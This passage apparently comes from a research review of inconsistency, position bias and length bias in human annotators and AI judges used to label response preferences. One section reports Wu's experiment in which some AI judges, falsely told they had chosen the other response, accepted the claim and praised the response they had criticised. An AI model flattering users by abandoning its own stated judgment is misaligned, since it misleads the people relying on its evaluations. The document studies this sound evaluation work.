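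PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers consider the same request in different words, which allows a test of whether wording affects ratings. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

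Annotators also rated the first reactor prompt as more harmful on average, by 79.6 to 64.7. Either the wording biased them or they saw a difference that the researchers did not. By contrast, two prompts about reverse-engineering an app had almost equal averages, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, as random noise would.

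### Whether inattention explains the results

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not account for these annotators' inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. They add that inconsistency depends on the wording and the type of content, which random carelessness would not explain. They found no separate group of bad annotators. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it.

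This reply is only partly convincing. An attention check catches someone who isn't reading at all, but an annotator can pass it and still skim a greeting. Low effort could also explain the link with content, since 26 of the 44 conflicts concerned generic or factual exchanges, where annotators had little reason to think hard about the score. Even the reactor ratings could come from skimming, because someone who missed the words about suppressing the shutdown might take the second prompt for an ordinary engineering question.

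Researchers could help separate the two explanations by paying a random half of the annotators to take more time, then checking whether their repeated ratings were closer together than those of the other half. If so, inattention would explain at least part of the inconsistency. If the annotators who took more time still gave the same greeting both 10 and 100, it would be better to remove greetings from the rating task.

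### Swapping people's choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone replaced their choice with the other option. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people miss such a swap. In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose between faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people online, each of whom compared 20 pairs of short chatbot responses. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants a single response on a new page, told them they had chosen it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice in writing. Four times per person, Wu showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

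In one case, the participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and said it was the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate".

The 9% figure counts objections, and some people probably noticed a swap without objecting. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the displayed response was not the one they had selected. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The content of the justifications points the same way:

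| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Praise too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

In 43.5% of the swaps, the participant either objected or wrote something that fit their original choice. Language models first sorted the responses and Wu's team checked the results by hand, so the exact shares depend on some judgment.

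Failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary, because a person can choose for a good reason and soon forget which of two similar texts they picked. Some of Wu's pairs may have been quite similar, since the selection rule excluded only pairs of nearly identical texts. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many choices were close.

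The swaps undermine the use of written justifications as evidence that an annotator had a considered preference. In about a fifth of cases, people gave specific reasons for preferring a response they had just rejected. Justifications for swapped responses were similar to genuine ones in length and timing, so a reviewer could not have used either to tell them apart. The swaps did not change the labels because they came after the choices.

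### Telling AI judges that they chose the other response

Wu ran a related test on fifteen language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model compared two responses and explained its choice. The next message calmly congratulated the model on preferring the other response and asked what made that one stronger. The question was whether the model would correct the mistake or start defending the response it had rejected. (Models gave way far more often when the user openly disagreed with them.)

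Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. In a separate pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught the mistake in 99 of 100 cases. Wu also describes a case in which DeepSeek-V3 first criticised a response as "unhelpful and repetitive", then called the same response focused and clear after the user claimed the model had made the opposite choice.

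Wu then repeated the test with only a letter, A or B, as the model's first answer. Without their earlier reasoning to read, four of the fifteen models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the mistake almost every time, and one model did better without its reasoning. Eleven models showed no significant increase in acceptance, although Wu's abstract describes it as surging to over 50%.

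Wu interprets the increase as a sign that some models detect the mistake by comparing the user's statement with their own earlier text, while others go back to the responses. The second claim is less certain because the model's original letter was still in the conversation, so a model could have corrected the user just by reading that letter.

Wu also found that models were more likely to accept the false statement when their original preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the dataset's human label and weak otherwise. A model can be confident and still disagree with that label, so this result may depend more on which response was better than on how settled the model's preference was.

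The results for people and models measure different abilities. Participants had to remember their choice, because the page no longer displayed both responses. The models could look up their choice, because the transcript contained both responses and their own verdict. If people could look back at a record of their choice, they would probably catch most swaps too. Removing the transcript would not make the tests equivalent, because the model would then have no memory of its choice and could only judge the pair again.

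### How often people and judges repeat a verdict

Asking for the same verdict again is a simpler test, and it works for both people and models. Suppose an evaluator chooses response A with probability $p$ each time and doesn't remember the earlier answer. Then

$$P(\text{same choice twice})=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

An evaluator who chooses between A and B at random repeats their first choice 50% of the time when asked again. One who chooses A 80% of the time repeats their first choice 68% of the time.

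In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The responses answered questions from their own past chats, so they should have had a better idea than most annotators of what they wanted. Some of the 24 changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals, since the form offered that option.

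When people had originally called a response "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The gap may mean that stronger preferences are more settled, but with so few comparisons it could also be due to chance.

A repeat rate of 68% is also little help in working out how the instability is distributed. On every pair, people might favour one response 80% of the time. Or they might have a firm preference that never changes on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these cases, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. But a developer would get weak evidence about every pair in the first case, and good evidence about some pairs and none about the others in the second.

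A narrower question can produce more consistent answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. But similarity is easier to define than quality, and a one-point change on a scale is not comparable to a reversed choice.

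AI judges can change their answers about as often as people do when their output includes some randomness. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested judges on questions from MT-Bench, and the most reliable one, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. On average, then, any two runs agreed at most about 74% of the time.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times. Both responses in each pair were good, which made the choice difficult. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the model's most common verdict for that pair. For a pair with that average rate, two runs chosen at random would disagree 23.5% of the time. Yagubyan varied the order of the responses between runs, so these figures include any effect of order. The instability was concentrated in about half of the pairs, and the models were nearly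 consistent on the rest.

Much of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word. In Yagubyan's test, temperature zero reduced the share of unusual verdicts to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. The rest probably came from small differences in how the provider's computers processed each request.

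Lowering the temperature makes a judge's answers more consistent without making its preference any stronger. Suppose a judge that answers with a single letter gives A a 60% probability. At a temperature of one, it chooses A in 60% of runs, and two runs agree 52% of the time. At zero, it chooses A every time. A judge that gives A a 99% probability would also choose A every time at zero, so perfect consistency at that temperature can hide a preference that is close to even.

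In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report the widest test of repetition. They gave 25 AI judges the same prompts twice, nearly always at temperature zero. Depending on the judge, the two runs agreed on which of two responses was better about 83% to 100% of the time. The model with the lowest agreement often failed to return a usable answer, so formatting failures may partly explain its changes. The test included no OpenAI models.

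Bellibatlu and colleagues also reworded the instruction while trying to keep its meaning, which is closer to the PluriHarms test of wording. For choices between two responses, this lowered agreement by an average of 4.5 percentage points beyond the judge's own inconsistency. For ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, it lowered agreement by 18 points. More than half of the 18-point drop disappeared when the researchers reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low".

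Evaluators have more ways to be inconsistent on a finer scale, so the rates from PRISM and PluriHarms may exaggerate how unstable simple choices are. However, the evidence for this comes from models, and wording can affect simple choices too. On ten of Yagubyan's difficult pairs, rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

How often a judge repeats its own answers also depends on how a developer runs it. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that submitted items in batches of fifty, its self-agreement fell from 96.5% to 88.1% on choices and from 99.8% to 68.4% on coherence ratings. The program did not let them set the temperature, so added randomness may explain part of the fall. The other items in each batch could also have influenced the verdicts, as they did in Xie and Alanwar's experiments.

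## The order in which two responses are shown

Position bias is the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Repeating a comparison shows how consistent the verdict is, and swapping the order of the two responses the second time can also reveal position bias. Survey researchers call a preference for the first option primacy and a preference for the last option recency.

### Options read and options heard

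Krosnick's theory of satisficing predicts primacy when respondents read the options and recency when they hear them. Someone reading a list on a card or screen usually starts at the top and can consider the first option for as long as they like. People also tend to look for reasons to accept an option before looking for reasons to reject it, so they may stop at the first option if it seems good enough. Later options get less thought or none, which produces primacy.

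When an interviewer reads a list aloud, respondents have little time to think about each early option before the next one begins. They remember the last option best and can start thinking about it once the reading stops, so they tend to choose it, which is called a recency effect.

The theory predicts primacy here because annotators read both responses on a screen. But a chatbot's response may be several hundred words long, far longer than a typical survey option. By the end of the second response, an annotator may have forgotten details of the first, and rereading it takes effort. Long texts could therefore produce recency even when people read them rather than hear them. Also, if the form requires annotators to rate each response before choosing between them, they can't simply stop at the first acceptable one. For preference labels, the theory is better at predicting that low effort will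 cause an order effect than at predicting its direction.

### Measuring position bias

The usual test gives an evaluator the same pair in both orders. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, describe the results with two numbers. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the evaluator prefers the same response in both orders. Preference fairness measures whether the inconsistent verdicts lean towards one of the two places. Their formula for it multiplies counts by rates and then rescales the result, but for two responses it simplifies to

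$$PF=\frac{N_{\text{second}}-N_{\text{first}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $N_{\text{first}}$ is the number on which the evaluator chose the response shown first in both orders, and $N_{\text{second}}$ is the number on which it chose the response shown second in both orders. A score of −1 means that the evaluator always chose the first response, and +1 that it always chose the second. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs and prefers the same response in both orders on 70 of them. On 24 pairs it chooses whichever response comes first, and on 6 whichever comes second. Its position consistency is 0.70 and its preference fairness is −0.18.

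Neither position consistency nor preference fairness is enough on its own. An evaluator who chooses by coin flip has a position consistency of 0.5 and a preference fairness of 0, which means the choices favor neither position, but they are also unrelated to the quality of the responses.

Randomness can also make a judge inconsistent, even when the order stays the same. To check for this, Shi and colleagues asked each judge the same question three times in the same order and recorded how often its answers matched its most common one. GPT-4's answers on MT-Bench matched 97% of the time, which implies that two runs in the same order would disagree about 6% of the time. After a swap, GPT-4 disagreed with itself on 18% of pairs, so most of its inconsistency was due to the order.

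### Two models of the bias

One way to describe position bias is to add a constant $b$ to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{first response wins})=\sigma(r_1-r_2+b)$$

A positive $b$ favours the response shown first, and a negative $b$ favours the one shown second. In this model, the order matters most when the two responses are close in quality. If $b$ is 1, the first of two equally good responses wins 73% of the time. With the same $b$, a response that is 4 points better than the other wins 99% of the time when shown first and 95% when shown second.

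The other model assumes that position alone settles a share $\lambda$ of the verdicts and that content settles the rest. Suppose the evaluator sees every pair in both orders, and that its content-based verdicts favour one source of responses at a rate of $q$. Then

$$P(\text{that source wins})=\frac{\lambda}{2}+(1-\lambda)\,q$$

The first term is halved because each source occupies the favoured place half of the time.

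Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) use this reasoning in *AI AI Bias* to explain how position bias can hide a strong preference. They asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. If 80% of choices go by position, and the other 20% favour the model's description 90% of the time, the observed rate is 40% + 18% = 58%. In Bradley-Terry terms, the gap between the two descriptions shrinks from 2.2 to 0.32, about a seventh of its real size.

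The 80% in this example has to be the share of choices determined by position, which Laurito and colleagues conflate with the share of times the first option wins. Choices based on content also go to the first option about half the time, so a judge that picks the first option 80% of the time may be choosing by position only 60% of the time. The observed rate in the example would then be 66%.

Their results suggest that a judge has no fixed position share. They report that Llama 3 70B chose the first product description 83% of the time. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and chooses the first description 83% of the time, it can't choose either source more than 67% of the time. Yet Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones 79% or 89% of the time, depending on how GPT-4 had been prompted to write them. Position must have mattered much less in those comparisons than in the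 ones that produced the 83% figure. The model with a constant $b$ allows for this, because a strong preference for GPT-4's descriptions would outweigh the effect of position.

### What the human data show

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of the HelpSteer3 dataset, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. In the remaining tasks, their scores averaged to zero. Most of the difference came from slight preferences, which favored the second response in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. If the team had ordered the responses at random and the annotators had ignored the order, chance would almost never produce a difference this large in a dataset of this size.

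Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured the response they had read last. The annotators had rated each response separately before choosing, and they scored the second higher for helpfulness more often too, in 39.3% of tasks against 33.9% for the first.

This match seems to favour the first explanation, since annotators don't have to choose the better response when they rate each one separately. But they could see both responses when they gave the ratings, so recency could have raised the second response's rating as well. Ratings from people who saw only one response would be a better check.

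Even if the whole lean is bias, it is small, corresponding to a $b$ of about −0.13 in the first model. Wang and colleagues contrast their gap of 5.1 percentage points with position bias of 25% to 75% in early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, but the figures aren't comparable. Those tests showed each pair in both orders and counted verdicts that followed the position. HelpSteer2-Preference records one order per pair, and its gap is what remains after errors towards the first response and errors towards the second cancel out. Annotators could have made many position-driven choices in both directions and still produced a gap of 5 points.

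Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed people both orders in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Their benchmark, CoBBLEr, tests AI judges for six biases, and they ran a smaller human study alongside it. For the order test, they paid 75 Mechanical Turk workers $2.50 each to make 30 comparisons, which covered 15 pairs of answers to a single question, with each pair shown in both orders. Workers clicked one button to see System A's answer and then another to see System B's.

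The study reports a human order bias of 0.20. This is the proportion of pairs on which a worker chose the same position both times, counting only the position for which this happened more often. It is lower than random guessing would produce, since a worker who guessed would choose the first position twice on 25% of pairs and the second position twice on another 25%.

The figure of 0.20 is compatible with having no position bias. A worker who picks the better answer 72% of the time, wherever it appears, will choose the first place twice on 20% of pairs and the second place twice on another 20%. But Koo and colleagues don't report the figure for the other place, and if it was much lower than 0.20, the workers did lean towards one side. The workers also saw both versions of a pair in the same batch, so some may have remembered an earlier choice and repeated it.

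The guessing baseline is just as misleading for AI judges. In the same benchmark, GPT-4 chose the response shown first in both orders on 17% of pairs, and the response shown second in both orders on 6%. Both figures are below the baseline because GPT-4 mostly preferred the same answer in both orders. Comparing the two figures with each other is a better test for position bias. When GPT-4's verdict followed the position, it favoured the first response almost three times as often as the second.

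The most recent human data come from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark with human and AI verdicts on the same pairs of responses. Five models answered 243 instructions spread across English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Pairing the five answers to each instruction gave ten comparisons, and 2,205 comparisons remained in total after the annotators rejected some. Fifteen in-house annotators judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing A, B or a tie on each and writing a justification.

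The annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each comparison and earned $25 an hour, or about $5 per comparison. They had far less reason to save effort than the Mechanical Turk workers, who earned about 8 cents per comparison. Still, when they didn't choose a tie, they chose response A 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety.

This looks like primacy, but the paper does not say whether the team randomised which response was A. If the pairs came from a fixed list of the five models, with the earlier model always shown as A, the first model would be A in all four of its comparisons and the last model in none. If the models near the top of the list also wrote better answers, A would win more often even without any position bias.

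The human evidence therefore doesn't even establish the direction of the bias. Annotators favored the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference and the first in PRIMEAPE, and differences in response quality could explain either result. Randomizing the order of the responses would have easily removed this problem.

### Twelve judges in both orders

For AI judges, Mikhailov and colleagues avoided the problem by running every comparison in both orders. Each judge gave verdicts on all five criteria in one call, then again with the responses reversed. The position score in the table counts +1 for a verdict for the response shown first, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie, averaged over both orders. A positive score means a lean towards the response shown first, which is the opposite of the sign convention for preference fairness. All figures are averages over languages and criteria.

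| Judge | Position score | Verdict unchanged by swap (%) | Usable verdicts in both orders (%) | First place won twice (%) | Second place won twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1 | 60.4 | 45.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.30 | 43.7 | 65.0 | 34.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.24 | 55.2 | 70.7 | 21.9 | 3.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | +0.23 | 41.9 | 54.6 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.19 | 70.9 | 99.1 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
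| GPT-4o mini | +0.16 | 67.0 | 98.6 | 22.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.13 | 63.8 | 78.4 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.01 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 86.8 | 100.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87.4 | 98.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1 | 90.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2 | 99.9 | 1.0 | 6.1 |

Seven of the twelve judges clearly favoured the first response shown. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first response shown in both orderings of the pair on almost half of its comparisons. The stronger judges had little or no lean, and GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second response. Some of the weak judges often failed to return a usable verdict, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B nearly always returned one and still favoured the first response.

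A judge can have a position score near zero and still change many of its verdicts when the order changes. Qwen3-32B has a score of −0.01, yet it changed about 32% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. It chose the same position in both orders on only about 11% of comparisons. On the other 21%, it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

Some of these changes would have happened without a swap. Most of the open models' answers involved some randomness, and Mikhailov and colleagues ran each prompt only once, without repeating any in the same order. But randomness alone can't explain the lean toward the first position, because it would not make the response shown first win in both orders thirteen times as often as the response shown second.

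The lean also depended on the question, averaging +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness. It was +0.20 or +0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and +0.07 to +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing such differences to language alone, because the languages also differed in their mix of tasks and the English answers came from older models.

Position bias can make a judge look better than it is. The human labels in PRIMEAPE favour response A, so a judge that tends to choose the first response will agree with some of them just because A is shown first. Reversing the order should remove this advantage. When the order was reversed, the judges' average agreement with the human labels fell only from 38.3 to 37.5, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to A, B and tie. In Spanish it rose slightly. Most of the agreement therefore didn't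 depend on position bias.

All twelve judges date from 2025 or earlier. The pattern in the table suggests that newer judges will have less position bias, but GPT-5 still changed about one verdict in six.

### How the bias changes with the task

The same judge can favour the first option on one task and the second on another. Laurito and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B picked the first option 63% of the time when choosing between product descriptions, but 17% of the time when choosing between abstracts of scientific papers.

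Shi and colleagues found similar changes among fifteen judges from 2025 or earlier. On MT-Bench, Claude 3 Haiku had a position consistency of 0.57 and leaned mildly toward the second response (+0.18). On DevBench, which covers software development, its consistency fell to 0.23 and its lean rose to +0.75, so it chose the second response almost regardless of content. GPT-4 was close to neutral on MT-Bench (+0.02) but leaned toward the first response on DevBench (−0.13). Developers therefore can't assume that a judge's position bias on one kind of task will be the same on another.

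Order can affect judgments more when a judge compares more than two responses. Shi and colleagues also had four judges choose the best of three responses in three different orders, and counted a judge as consistent only if it chose the same response each time. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 with two responses to 0.68 with three. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34, which may partly reflect the stricter test.

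They also report that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, as the model with a constant $b$ predicts. However, their method partly guarantees this result. They measured the quality gap by how far a response's win rate was from 50%, and counted every inconsistent verdict as half a win for each side. A judge that chooses by position pushes the win rates towards 50% and makes the responses look equally good. If its position consistency is 60%, no win rate can be more than 30 points from 50%. The conclusion is plausible, and Llama 3 70B's verdicts on GPT-4's product descriptions support it, but a fair test would need a measure of quality from someone other than the judge.

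*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports the widest range of results. It reanalyzes a later version of the product experiment, which added films and used five models as both writers and judges. The reanalysis covers 27 runs that recorded which text came first. In each run, one judge compared one model's descriptions with human ones, in both orders. The judge chose the text in the same position both times for 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. One judge picked the first text 92% of the time. GPT-3.5 picked it only 11% of the time when it judged GPT-4's film summaries.

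That last figure may be unstable. Żatuchin found two runs of the GPT-3.5 comparison from the same day, with first-choice rates of 11% and 49%. GPT-3.5 often failed to make a valid choice on these summaries, which may have affected these rates. The judges are old, but the example shows why one measurement of position bias may not be enough.

### Position or label

In most tests, the responses swap places but the labels stay where they are. The first response is always called A and the second B. If a judge tends to produce the letter A, it will look as though it favours the first place. To include this in the first model, let $c$ be the pull of the letter A, and let $L$ be +1 when the first response has that letter and −1 when the second does:

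$$P(\text{first response wins})=\sigma(r_1-r_2+b+cL)$$

If the first response is always labeled A, then $L$ is always +1 and the test can only measure $b+c$. Separating $b$ from $c$ also requires prompts in which the first response is labeled B, so each pair needs four prompts. Annotation forms have the same problem, and because the first response is usually also on the left of the screen, the measurement includes any effect of screen side too.

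CoBBLEr calls the responses "System Star" and "System Square" instead of using letters. Its results suggest that names can matter a great deal. When Koo and colleagues used the actual model names, the share of pairs on which GPT-4 chose the same position in both orders rose from 23% to 79%, though they acknowledge that random names might have had a similar effect. GPT-4 had been the most consistent judge in the benchmark, so it is strange that its consistency fell to 21%, which is much worse than guessing. The result needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

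The distinction matters if a developer hopes to fix the bias by changing the labels, because that would not change $b$. Showing the responses in both orders counteracts either cause, because each response then gets the favoured place and the favoured letter once.

### What swapping removes and what it loses

The easiest remedy is to randomise the order of each pair, which requires no extra judgments and prevents position bias from systematically favouring one model over another. A response that won because it came first is still recorded as the winner, but such errors now favour each model about equally and act as noise. When several annotators judge the same pair, a developer can also show half of them the reverse order, so that pooling their verdicts cancels some of the bias in the resulting label.

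A developer can afford to run an AI judge on both orders every time, because a label costs only a cent or two even after the cost doubles. It is harder to decide what to do when the two verdicts conflict.

When a judge's choice changes after the two responses are swapped, many developers count the pair as a tie, or as half a win for each response. This removes the position bias from the results, but it treats a judge that chose by position the same as one that found the responses equally good. In CoBBLEr, an early chatbot called Baize chose the second answer in both orders on 95% of pairs. Under this scoring, Baize would appear to have no position bias and to consider the answers in nearly all pairs equally good.

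Others discard the inconsistent pairs. The remaining pairs are not a random sample, because they tend to be the ones on which the judge had a strong preference. Suppose the better response leads by 1 point and the position bias $b$ is also 1. It then wins 88% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second. Without position bias, it would win 73% of the time.

| What the developer does with the two verdicts | Estimated win rate of the better response |
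|---|---|
| Averages the win rates, or counts conflicts as half a win each | 69% |
| Discards pairs with conflicting verdicts | 88% |
| Averages the log-odds from the two orders | 73% |

Averaging the win rates makes the preference look slightly too weak, and discarding the conflicts makes it look much too strong. Averaging the log-odds gives the right answer because $b$ is added in one order and subtracted in the other, so it cancels. But this requires the judge's probability for each verdict, or many repeated runs to estimate it. A single letter from each order isn't enough. It also assumes that the first model is correct. If position instead settles a fixed share of verdicts regardless of content, discarding the conflicts gives the right answer.

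When Żatuchin removed the items on which the same position won in both orders, the share of verdicts favouring model-written text changed by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 points at most.

A developer who stores only the average also can't distinguish between judges that behave differently. One judge might choose a model's description on 58% of products and make the same choices after the order is swapped. Another might choose by position on 80% of products and choose the model's description on 90% of the rest. Both average 58%, but the first has a mild preference and the second has a strong one that it rarely acts on. Keeping both verdicts for each pair shows the difference.

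For the same reason, averaging over both orders doesn't make judges comparable with each other. In Żatuchin's data, after this averaging, Llama 3.1 70B seemed biased against its own product descriptions, choosing them 19.5 points less often than the other judges did, and Mixtral 8x22B seemed biased towards its own by 12.1 points. Llama chose by position on 72% of its own descriptions, compared with an average of 26% for the other judges, which pulled its win rate towards 50%. Among products on which the judge made the same choice in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions only 1.9 points more often than the others did, and Mixtral 0.2 points more often.

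## Length and formatting

Length bias means favouring a longer response more than its content merits. An annotator can see which of two responses is longer without reading them. In PRIMEAPE, the two responses in a pair differed by 91 words on average, enough to notice at a glance. Judging by length is a tempting substitute for reading because it also seems sensible, since a long answer suggests that its writer knew a lot or took some trouble.

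AI judges may also favor longer answers. Saving effort can't explain this preference, but they may have learned it from human text and labels in which longer answers tended to be preferred.

### What a raw preference for length can show

AI judges often choose the longer of two texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. That analysis compared answers to the same question and adjusted for position and for which model wrote the answer.

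Neither result proves bias, because longer answers often contain more information. A short reply about a medicine may leave out an important side effect. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis which concluded that longer responses win mainly because they carry more information. It also describes evidence that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong, so information can't fully explain the preference for length.

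A rate near 50% doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased either. In the 2023 CoBBLEr benchmark, Koo and colleagues found that people preferred the longer response 52% of the time, compared with 53% for the early chatbot Vicuna, 56% for GPT-4 and 63% for ChatGPT. But these people were the Mechanical Turk workers who earned about 8 cents per comparison, and a worker who clicked at random would also choose the longer response half the time.

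PRIMEAPE's annotators, who spent 12 minutes on each comparison, favoured the longer response 68% of the time when judging overall quality. If annotators favoured longer responses mainly to save effort, the hurried workers should have shown a stronger preference. The two studies used different responses and asked different questions, so this isn't a fair test of the effort explanation, but PRIMEAPE's result does show that careful reading doesn't eliminate the preference.

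### Judges and people on the same pairs

To allow for the extra content in longer responses, researchers can compare how often judges and people choose the longer response on the same pairs. Using PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose it in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. The gap was largest for GPT-4o mini, at 11.3 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

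The gap depended heavily on how much the two responses differed in length. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when they differed by less than 25% and +9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

The split by criterion is harder to read, because these shares count each tie as half a choice for the longer response.

| Criterion | People favouring the longer (%) | Judges favouring the longer (%) | Gap (points) | Ties called by people (%) |
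|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 65.4 | 66.8 | +1.4 | 42.7 |
| Naturalness | 59.4 | 65.9 | +6.5 | 38.4 |
| Truthfulness | 57.2 | 63.4 | +6.2 | 72.4 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 57.2 | +6.2 | 94.6 |
| Overall quality | 67.8 | 71.0 | +3.2 | 13.8 |

Suppose two evaluators both prefer the longer response on 70% of the pairs for which they name a winner, and a tie counts as half a preference for the longer response. The longer response's share is then 60% for an evaluator who calls ties on half of all pairs, and 68% for one who calls ties on a tenth. The judges in PRIMEAPE called far fewer ties than people did, so some of the gap between them on truthfulness and safety may come from ties rather than length. The figure for overall quality is more reliable because people seldom called ties there.

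Better evidence of an extra preference for length comes from pairs that a person called a tie but for which the judge named a winner. The judge chose the longer response in 68.7% of these pairs. If the person was right that the responses were equally good, the rate should have been about 50%.

The gap also varied by language, and in two of the seven it reversed.

| Language | People favouring the longer (%) | Gap, all twelve judges (points) | Gap without the three weakest judges (points) |
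|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 52.7 | +8.9 | +9.7 |
| Spanish | 53.6 | +8.9 | +10.8 |
| Urdu | 63.9 | +8.1 | +10.7 |
| English | 53.9 | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| French | 60.5 | +3.1 | +5.2 |
| Yoruba | 59.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Hindi | 77.0 | −2.8 | +0.4 |

The reversals in Hindi and Yoruba are small, and they disappear without the three judges that most often failed to return a usable verdict. Random error would produce this pattern. If people choose the longer response 77% of the time, a judge that makes the same choices except for random mistakes on a fifth of pairs will choose it only 66% of the time. An unreliable judge can therefore appear to favor longer responses less than people do, even if its mistakes have nothing to do with length.

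The French average understates the reversal. Judges favoured longer French responses less often than people did, by 10.5 points on relevance and 6.9 points on overall quality. On naturalness, judges favoured them 12.6 points more often, which offsets these gaps in the average, but people called a tie on 95% of the French naturalness comparisons.

These language figures may also reflect the tastes of a few people. Only fifteen annotators covered the seven languages between them, and only one person labelled each pair. The pairs also came from just five models per language. In Hindi, GPT-4o mini's responses averaged 298 words and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averaged 125, so an annotator who preferred GPT-4o mini's answers for other reasons would appear to prefer longer ones.

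Like PRIMEAPE's average, two other comparisons with human scores suggest that judges favor longer answers more than people do. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges' scores rose with length in a regression that used human scores as the reference. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which covers questions about software code, judges gave lower scores than people overall, but the gap was 4.85 points for answers under 100 words and 1.16 points for answers of 100 to 300 words. Length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in this gap.

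The strongest contrary evidence comes from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. They tested six judges on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and on a set of responses that people had rated one at a time. Their model treats a judge's score as the human score plus adjustments for features of the text:

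$$Z^{\text{judge}}=\beta Z^{\text{human}}+\gamma_1(\text{length})+\gamma_2(\text{bold text})+\dots$$

If $\gamma_1$ is positive, the judge rewards length more than people do. It was negative for all six judges on both datasets, so they favoured shorter answers than people did. When Maia Polo and colleagues looked only at technical questions on Chatbot Arena, the differences between judges and people were no longer significant, though this left less data.

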